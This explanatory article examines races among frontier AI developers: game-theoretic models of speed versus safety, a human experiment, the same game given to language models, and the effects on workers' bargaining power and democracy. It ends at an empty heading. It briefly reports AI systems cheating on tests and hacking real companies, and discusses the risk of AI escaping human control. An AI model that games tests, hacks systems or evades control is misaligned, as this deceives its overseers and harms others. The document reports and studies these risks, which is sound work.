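# Competition among AI developers and its effect on workers' bargaining power and democratic control

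## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason, produce software and operate a computer. These models already do some of the work that people are paid to do, and the companies intend them to do much more. Economists, AI researchers, labour organisations and the head of one leading company have warned that ordinary people could lose more than their jobs. Employers and governments consider ordinary people's interests partly because they need those people. If AI removes that need quickly, people may lose their influence over both.

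The full argument has four steps:

1. Racing reduces caution. Each AI company builds and releases models faster than is careful, because its rivals do.
2. Automation weakens workers. As AI takes over tasks, employers can more easily do without the people who used to perform them.
3. Weaker workers and stronger companies reduce democratic control. Citizens whose labour matters less, facing a few very powerful companies, lose their grip on government.
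4. The change may be permanent. Those who gain power can use it to block any return.

### What each step needs

In step 1, a company is racing if it develops or deploys AI faster than it would choose to if its rivals slowed down too. Frequent releases alone don't show this, because a company might choose to release a model every two months whatever its rivals did. Step 1 requires that companies are racing in this sense, and that they gain the extra speed by cutting back on testing and safeguards rather than by using better tools. It fails if investors or the companies' own ambition would drive them just as fast without rivals. It also fails if competition makes companies more careful, for example because customers leave a supplier whose product causes problems.

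Much of the worry about caution concerns the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a year leaves about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and a hazard of 2 percent leaves about 82 percent. But 2 percent a year for five years carries about the same total risk as 1 percent a year for ten. Someone who says that racing makes the world less safe has to show that it raises the yearly hazard without shortening the dangerous period enough to offset the increase.

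Step 2 is about bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by doing without you. A worker's bargaining power depends on her outside option and her employer's fallback. Her outside option is what she would get without an agreement with this employer, such as another job or unemployment benefit. The employer's fallback is what the firm would earn without her, for example by using AI instead. Step 2 holds only if AI improves employers' fallbacks by more than it raises the value workers add, across enough of the economy that workers cannot escape by changing jobs. It is wrong if AI mostly makes people more productive without making them easier to replace, or if new jobs that need people appear as fast as old ones disappear.

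Democratic control, the subject of step 3, is the ability of citizens to decide how power is used, including the power of AI companies, through elections, law and organised pressure. The step holds only if governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes, and would respond less if they did not. It also requires that AI concentrate power, meaning that a few people or organisations come to hold a growing share of economic, political or coercive capacity. The step would be refuted if most people's labour in a country had lost its value and voters there still taxed and regulated AI companies as they chose.

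Step 4 requires that the ordinary remedies stop working. This is called lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse. Elections, strikes, competition law and new rivals have all undone concentrations of power before, so anyone defending the step has to explain why none of them would do so again. A single remedy that kept working would refute it. This is also the hardest step to test, since nobody can observe permanence in advance. A slow version of steps 2 to 4 is called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the roles that made institutions respond to them.

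### Frontier developers, training and deployment

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. At the start of December 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close behind with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

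Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. The top open model in the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose maker had not yet released the weights. Versions of DeepSeek and GLM led among models whose weights were already available.

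California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, instead defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. The computing threshold is easy to check, but it measures how much computation went into training, not what the model can do. A company that found a way to train with less computation could reach the frontier without crossing the threshold, so capability is the better test.

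Training a model means producing it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Deploying a model means putting it to use. A company can deploy a model among its own staff, out of customers' sight, for months before any release.

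Workers outside the AI companies are affected only by the deployment of models, while developers can race to train them without those workers seeing it. California's SB 53 applies mostly to deployment. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. It also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safeguards before training began, but the governor vetoed it.

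Internal use is also where recursive self-improvement would start. The term means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors. Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI is already taking on more of this research. Fully automating it could make frontier AI capabilities advance much faster than they do now. That is one reason for the interest in pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In one version, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and discussed by Kaplan, companies would adopt common limits on their models and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

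### Three contests that share a name

People say "the AI race" of at least three different contests.

AI companies compete to build the best model and win the customers and investors that come with it. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Step 1 is about this competition.

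Most of step 2 happens through competition among employers, for whom adopting AI is one way to get ahead. An insurer that automates its claims department can undercut one that does not. The insurers' managers need not care which AI company is winning, and they would face the same pressure to automate if a single company sold AI to everyone.

The United States and China compete for military and economic advantage. Their governments can push their companies to hurry or exempt them from rules that would slow them down. The governments could also sign a treaty, which no company can do.

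The contests intensify one another. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers called for tools to pace AI and wrote of pressure on "each company—and country" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). But a remedy for one contest may not affect the others. If the three leading companies agreed to train nothing more capable for two years, employers could still spend that time adopting existing models, which many have barely begun to do.

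### Wages, bargaining power and political power

Wages and bargaining power can move separately, but they are easy to confuse because they usually move together. Suppose a claims handler and the insurance company she works for settle on a wage halfway between the least she would accept and the most the firm would pay.

| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the firm earns with her, before paying her | $100,000 | $130,000 |
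| What the firm earns without her (its fallback) | $0 | $40,000 |
| The most the firm would pay to keep her | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| What she could earn elsewhere (her outside option) | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Her pay, halfway between the last two | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| What the firm loses if she leaves | $25,000 | $10,000 |

Her pay has gone up by $5,000, but a threat to leave or strike now gives her much less leverage, because losing her would cost the firm $10,000 a year instead of $25,000. She got the raise because other employers, such as hospitals and builders, were short of staff and paid more, so the insurer had to keep up. If those employers also learn to do without people and her outside option drops back to $50,000, her pay will fall to $70,000, less than she earned before the software arrived. Until then, her loss of bargaining power would not be visible from wage figures alone.

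The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, is a broader measure with the same weakness. It can fall even when every worker gets a raise, if profits grow faster than pay. It measures how income was divided, while bargaining power is what workers could win if they pressed for it.

Political power is also distinct from bargaining power, since a person can have either without the other. A retired miner has no bargaining power over any employer but can still help vote a government out, while a foreign engineer on a work visa may bargain very well but have no vote. Showing that workers are weaker therefore doesn't show that citizens are weaker, and Step 3 needs its own argument about why governments heed their citizens.

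### Who accepts which steps

A reader can accept one step of the argument without accepting the next one or the one before. Someone may agree that automation weakens workers but deny that the race between developers has anything to do with it. On that view, the technology itself causes the harm, and a careful monopolist selling the same software would cause it too. Someone else may believe that racing makes AI dangerous but expect workers to do fine. A company that tests its models thoroughly could still release a safe, reliable product that replaces every call centre worker in the country.

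Because the steps are independent, the whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of them. A reader who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 24 percent. Democracy could still suffer the same loss by another route, so the remaining 76 percent is not the chance that it will be fine. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that concentrated power could disrupt democratic processes even if AI disrupts work only slowly.

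Few writers defend every step of the argument. Drago and Laine (2025) come closest in *The Intelligence Curse*. They start with a "trillion-dollar arms race" to automate all work, and argue that employers will replace staff because competitors will crush them otherwise. Powerful actors will then lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, and today's power structures may become fixed. Drago and Laine deny that any of this is inevitable. In a later essay in the series, they grant that cultures and institutions strongly resist change, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run.

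In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats a similar sequence as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for. In his account, rivalry between states pushes governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, the companies absorb much of the economy, and elites who no longer need the population lose their reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho argues that the first part of this sequence depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competitors, but the break between elites and everyone else does not. Expecting cheap AI from many suppliers therefore answers only the first part of the argument.

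Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made most of the points separately. In a January 2026 essay, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the commercial race will make it harder to focus on the risk of AI acting against human wishes. He expects AI to displace many workers, and he argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole. Fortune (2026) reports that he also worries that fortunes in the trillions will buy a few people outsize political influence. Amodei runs one of the companies in the race, which is relevant to his conclusion that only legislation can fix its effects.

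Other papers start later in the causal chain. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weakened democracy then fails to restrain inequality. Any large displacement of workers could start this loop, whether or not AI companies are racing each other. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and treats the loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible". Competition is a major part of that paper's argument, but it extends across society, to firms, states and even cultures, so a truce between AI developers would not end it.

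Some people accept that AI developers are racing each other but don't take the argument further. In September 2026, the sponsors of several state AI safety laws warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI labs were racing while their systems cheated on tests and hacked real companies. Their case rests on safety and doesn't depend on anyone losing a job to AI.

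Labour and civil-society groups tend to share the fear for workers but dispute its cause. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Data & Society, 2026) describes the sprint towards an "AI-first" economy as a set of deliberate decisions, which fits poorly with the claim that companies are trapped by their rivals. The AI Now Institute likewise blames an industry whose incentives conflict with working people's interests. The sharpest disagreement comes from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to American unions. Its paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* traces workers' weakness to decades of policy choices and holds that technology could easily raise wages in a more balanced labour market. If that is right, AI threatens workers because they were already weak, and step 2 has cause and effect the wrong way round. The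 two accounts are compatible up to a point, since even a strong union finds it harder to bargain with an employer that has a good fallback. But they imply different remedies. On the Economic Policy Institute's account, rebuilding workers' bargaining position would help them a great deal, and slowing the AI companies down would do little.

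## Why would AI companies go faster than they would all prefer?

Suppose two AI companies compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading the market, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize for both. If both develop carefully, each has an even chance of winning and can expect to win 50 on average.

Now suppose one of them races while the other stays careful. Racing raises its chance of winning to 75 percent but adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The racer can expect 90 percent of 75, or 67.5, and its careful rival can expect 90 percent of 25, or 22.5. If both race, their chances of winning are equal and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, so each can expect 80 percent of 50, or 40.

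| What a company can expect | If its rival is careful | If its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By being careful | 50 | 22.5 |
| By racing | 67.5 | 40 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, racing yields 67.5 instead of 50, and if the rival races, racing yields 40 instead of 22.5. So both companies race and get 40 each, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both were careful. This can happen even if neither is reckless or wrong about the danger. A single owner of both companies would never race, because it would win the prize either way.

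The racer gains at its rival's expense in two ways. It reduces the rival's expected winnings by 25, and it makes the rival bear part of the new risk. The two companies lose a combined 10 from that risk, and 2.5 of this loss falls on the rival, which did nothing to cause it.

This race stops only when each racer adds more than one third to the risk of catastrophe. Above that level, a company does better by being careful, whether its rival races or is careful. Just below it, both companies still race, and the chance of catastrophe is nearly two thirds.

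Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this trade-off an early mathematical form. In their model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up, and the team with the highest score, ability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is also the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. When no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

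μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind a rival winning) to 1 (a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. If the two teams halve their enmity, their risk disappears. Adding teams increases the risk because a team's own corner-cutting can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each new rival makes it less likely to win.

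In the paper, the two teams' risk surprisingly rises from 50 to 67 percent if they can see each other's ability, because a leader with a close rival gives up more safety to stay ahead.

### Does adding companies make it worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe when the company builds AGI, but it also slows the company down and reduces its chance of getting there first.

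If more companies share the same total resources, and the technology stays the same, each company puts a larger share of what it has into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, building AGI has a positive expected payoff for the companies. Above it, the expected payoff is negative, but they race anyway. This can be rational. Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI would be worth 100 to the company that built it, that every company would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. Building AGI then has an expected value of 40 minus 120, or −80, so every company would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it at the same risk, a company that stands aside can expect −120, so racing is still the better choice. Dziuda writes in an article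 from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the companies race "because other firms are racing", and that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

This would explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology. It would also explain why they might sincerely ask for regulation, since with a rule that applies to every company, none has to choose between safety and keeping up.

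The critical size also matters for attempts to slow AI by limiting chips or money. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical size, companies can use the extra resources to increase both safety and speed, so AGI may be less dangerous when it arrives. Above it, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry of two or three companies.

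I would not put much weight on the number of companies by itself, though.

 

Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, had reached the opposite result a year earlier, with a model in which additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels of risk can last. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make companies too slow, because each may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. They find premature deployment more likely when moving first brings an advantage and when the companies' technologies are similar.

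The models also disagree sharply about whether fear of catastrophe slows companies down. In the two-company example, enough danger ends the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. In Tan's model, players choose when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe hurts both of them, whoever causes it. The harm therefore reduces the payoffs from going first and from going second, and it cancels out when a player compares the two. A worse catastrophe doesn't deter either player and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

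In the two-company example, a company that holds back removes the risk it would have added, but Tan's player expects the rival to deploy anyway, so holding back doesn't reduce the risk. A company's beliefs about its rival may therefore matter more than its estimate of the danger. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Sharing the prize, or making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, eliminates the suicide region.

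### When companies can respond to each other

The table of payoffs above treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* objects to this.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If a careful rival would respond to racing by racing, a company in the example is choosing between 50 if both stay careful and 40 if both race, so it should stay careful.

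*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds such responses into a model of two companies that can switch at any moment to any speed between a full stop and full speed. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant pace slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the company gets further above. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. Pacing, in this model, means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

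Each company earns profits continuously rather than competing for a single prize. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the safety pace as a fraction of full speed. If only one company slows to the safety pace, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress reduces its profits by less.

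The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of going at full speed from the threshold. When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the amounts are 1 and 0.5, and there are three cases.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | What both companies prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Full speed only | Full speed together |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either full speed or pacing | Pacing together |
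| Above 1 | Pacing only | Pacing together |

When the hazard is low, both companies go at full speed because they like the result. Each would go just as fast if its rival offered to slow down, so this isn't racing in the sense of step 1. The public may still be worse off, because the companies in the model count only their own profits. An agreement between the companies wouldn't help, because neither wants one.

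The middle case fits the question better. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two tied companies at the threshold would each be about 16 percent better off pacing forever than going at full speed forever. But a company with a small lead loses about 1.5 percent if it slows down for a rival that never does. Pacing and going at full speed are both stable outcomes, and the companies' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. They can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma in the two-company example.

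When the hazard is high, full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by going only as fast as safety progresses for a while, even if its rival never slows down. But if the companies are already far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps going.

Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company deploys new capabilities after a fixed delay and that its rival can't see them until then. If the delay is six months and safety advances half as fast as capabilities could, a company that secretly stops pacing gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. The rival then races too, but the lead remains. In the middle case, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Companies that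 want to pace therefore have a reason to let an outside evaluator watch their internal research.

Secrecy is harmful here, even though Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge is harmful in their model, because their teams choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that compete day after day can also use what they know to detect when a rival breaks a truce. Frontier developers are closer to the second situation, so openness about internal models looks better than the older paper would suggest.

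### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster three equal companies go because they are racing. The calculation covers a takeoff period that starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5 percent throughout.

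In this model, delay both reduces hazard and adds to it. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year's worth cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. But a slower company also spends more months at each level with dangerous AI models in use. The value of one more month of delay is the hazard it removes minus the hazard it adds. A company slows down as long as this value exceeds a certain threshold.

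If one rule sets the pace for all three, the hurdle is just the cost of waiting for the money, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. The prize will go to one of the three whatever the pace, so nobody has to hurry to win it. A racing company has a much higher hurdle:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly cost of waiting. The first term arises because each company counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With three companies, this term alone means a month's delay must bring three times as much safety as under a common rule, or 0.75 percent. The second term comes from the contest for the prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. With π at one half and κ at 0.075, the contest adds 7.5 percent, which brings the total to 8.25 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle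 under a common rule.

Gan then removes the contest and the shared hazard one at a time. The length of the second case in the table comes from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
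| Separate companies, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

AI companies take more risk when racing than under a common rule because they compete for a prize and because each ignores some of the hazard it adds. Removing the competition first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between the two cases. If each company first has to count all the hazard it adds, the competition accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, competition explains 65 percent of the gap. Either effect alone would produce much less than the full gap.

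The 69 months should not be read as advice. The model's common rule cuts capability research almost to nothing, yet the period only quadruples, because the supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan leaves out what customers pay the companies in the meantime and what the public would gain from having better AI sooner, which are both reasons for a faster pace. Gan also leaves out the losses from a catastrophe that fall on people outside the companies, which are a reason for a slower one.

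The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the 40 percent chance under strict regulation are also assumptions. They are judgments, not measurements, and come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model can show how strong the contest would have to be to produce that pace, and how far that pace is from the common pace that would be best for the companies themselves.

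These results depend most on the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average. Below about 12 percent, what companies lose by waiting and their neglect of one another's risk are enough to push them past the assumed speed without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, as Gan notes, although those estimates don't assume a rushed takeoff. Someone who accepts such figures can still believe that companies go too fast, but has less reason to blame the contest.

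### Publication, restraint and audits

One of Gan's results runs against the usual worry about giving technology away. If every company published its capabilities research at once, none could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each company's research would also advance all three together, and each company's share of the time saved would match its share of the added danger. Each would then weigh the danger as the whole industry would, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule even without that rule.

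Real publication falls well short of this. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and it can hold back its best ideas. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too. It counts only the danger of AI escaping human control, not the danger of people misusing AI, so it can't show that publication would be safe overall. Releasing an open-weight AI model is an even weaker step, since outsiders get the finished model but not necessarily the research behind it or the work on its successor.

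One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the drop if the rule bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

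Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a company keeps without winning, and they may speed up if it is small. In Gan's main example, rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint. A careful company therefore can't count on rivals following its example, though its caution would lower the risk somewhat even if they didn't.

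The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. An audit can make a company do more safety work, but it doesn't change what the company would gain by arriving a month earlier. If audits led all three companies to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent at the speed they would then choose. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

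Part of the benefit is lost because the companies speed up, raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. That would leave nothing for customers, which no real company would accept, so the speedup in the model is probably too large. The result is similar under a milder assumption. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their speed unchanged, but only to 66 percent once they sped up. The audits would still be worth having, but they wouldn't slow the companies down.

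### Is there a finish line?

All of this assumes there is something to gain by arriving early. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that there is little. They write mainly about the United States and China, but most of their argument applies to companies too.

Some argue that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line. Companies also learn from their competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also train their models on the outputs of rivals' models. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved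 more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Finally, customers can switch easily, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network because their friends are there.

The objection is to the assumed reward for being first. In the two-company example, racing raises a company's chance of winning the whole prize from 50 to 75 percent, and the result depends on the size of that increase. If racing raised the chance only to 55 percent, a company racing against a careful rival could expect 49.5, less than the 50 it would get by being careful. Against a racing rival, it could expect 40.5 by being careful and 40 by racing. Neither company would gain by racing. The same is true if racing still gives a 75 percent chance of winning but the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. This objection would weaken Tan's argument the most, because Tan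 assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing.

Other models produce a race under weaker assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, only higher profits for a company while it is ahead, and full speed can still be an equilibrium. In Gan's model, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, and a four-month lead, like the one o1 had, raises its chance only from 33 to about 40 percent. That modest advantage is enough to produce the 18-month race, given the other assumptions. If being early counts for half as much, the race lengthens to 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it counts for nothing, the companies still go somewhat faster than they would under the common rule, because each ignores part of the danger it creates.

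So the objection weakens the case for expecting a race without removing it, and how much depends on how long leads last. The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's four months suggest that leads are short, but the best closed models still have a clear lead over the best open ones. Leaks can also help the companies behind to move faster, even as they leave the leader with less to gain from speed.

Recursive self-improvement would be the main exception. If the first AI able to improve itself pulled steadily away from the rest, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and progress would still have to wait for chips, factories and electricity. They argue that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, unless self-improvement alone produced exponential growth.

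The prize for being first may be small, but that would slow companies down only if they believed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from what companies expect to gain by being first, and a company that expects an enormous prize will race for it even if it turns out to be small. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about governments, whose talk of a race can start one. Each side sees the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

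## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

In theory, a company with close rivals has reason to trade safety for speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave this way by paying them to run competing imaginary technology companies.

### People in a race

Each participant played against one opponent. In each round, both chose, without knowing the other's choice, between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied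 split the prize.

At the end of the race, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on her group. Losers faced no setback and kept their small earnings.

These rules make even a tiny lead valuable. In the 90 percent group, two players who always choose Safe in a race of nine rounds, the average length, get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even with a 10 percent chance of a setback, while her opponent gets 8.6. If both choose Unsafe once, each can expect 54. Each player therefore has an incentive to take one risk, even though both do worse if they both take it.

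The 340 people who finished the game took many more risky steps than that. After the first round, they chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time.

| Maximum chance of a setback | How often players chose Unsafe | Points each could expect if both always chose Unsafe for nine rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

In the 10 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more than the 59 points they would get by always choosing Safe, so racing wasn't a mistake. In the 90 percent group, racing was a serious mistake, because a winner who chose Unsafe at the group's average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

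The results supported neither preregistered prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than players facing 60 percent, and players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. The 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, with a different mix of nationalities, and the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for players' backgrounds.

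Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that she would choose Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when her opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. In an analysis that allows for this, the odds were only about a third higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

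The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, and the paper's title, which refers to this effect, overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. When all situations were pooled, trailing did not raise the odds of choosing Unsafe.

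### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano at 54 percent.

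The models had no common strategy. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, as if it feared falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's boss as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower how often the models chose Unsafe.

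It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, worked out the current state of a race 37 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters, and they depended on which letter stood for which option. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but their choices are still weak evidence of why a company would cut a safety test.

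Human players are a better guide, and their behaviour counts against the idea that only unusually reckless people would race. Ordinary people took risks that could cost them their own winnings, and they seem to have taken more risks when an opponent did. But every participant had a rival, and Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so nobody can tell how much of the 58 percent came from competition and how much from the higher pay. A control group could have played alone, with the same payments and risks, for a prize that depended on reaching a fixed number of steps.

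The game also leaves out harm to others, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An accident at an AI company could hurt its rivals and everyone else, which should make real companies more reckless than the players. But companies answer to regulators, customers and employees, and they could lose much more than the £2 at stake in the game.

### Less testing, weaker promises

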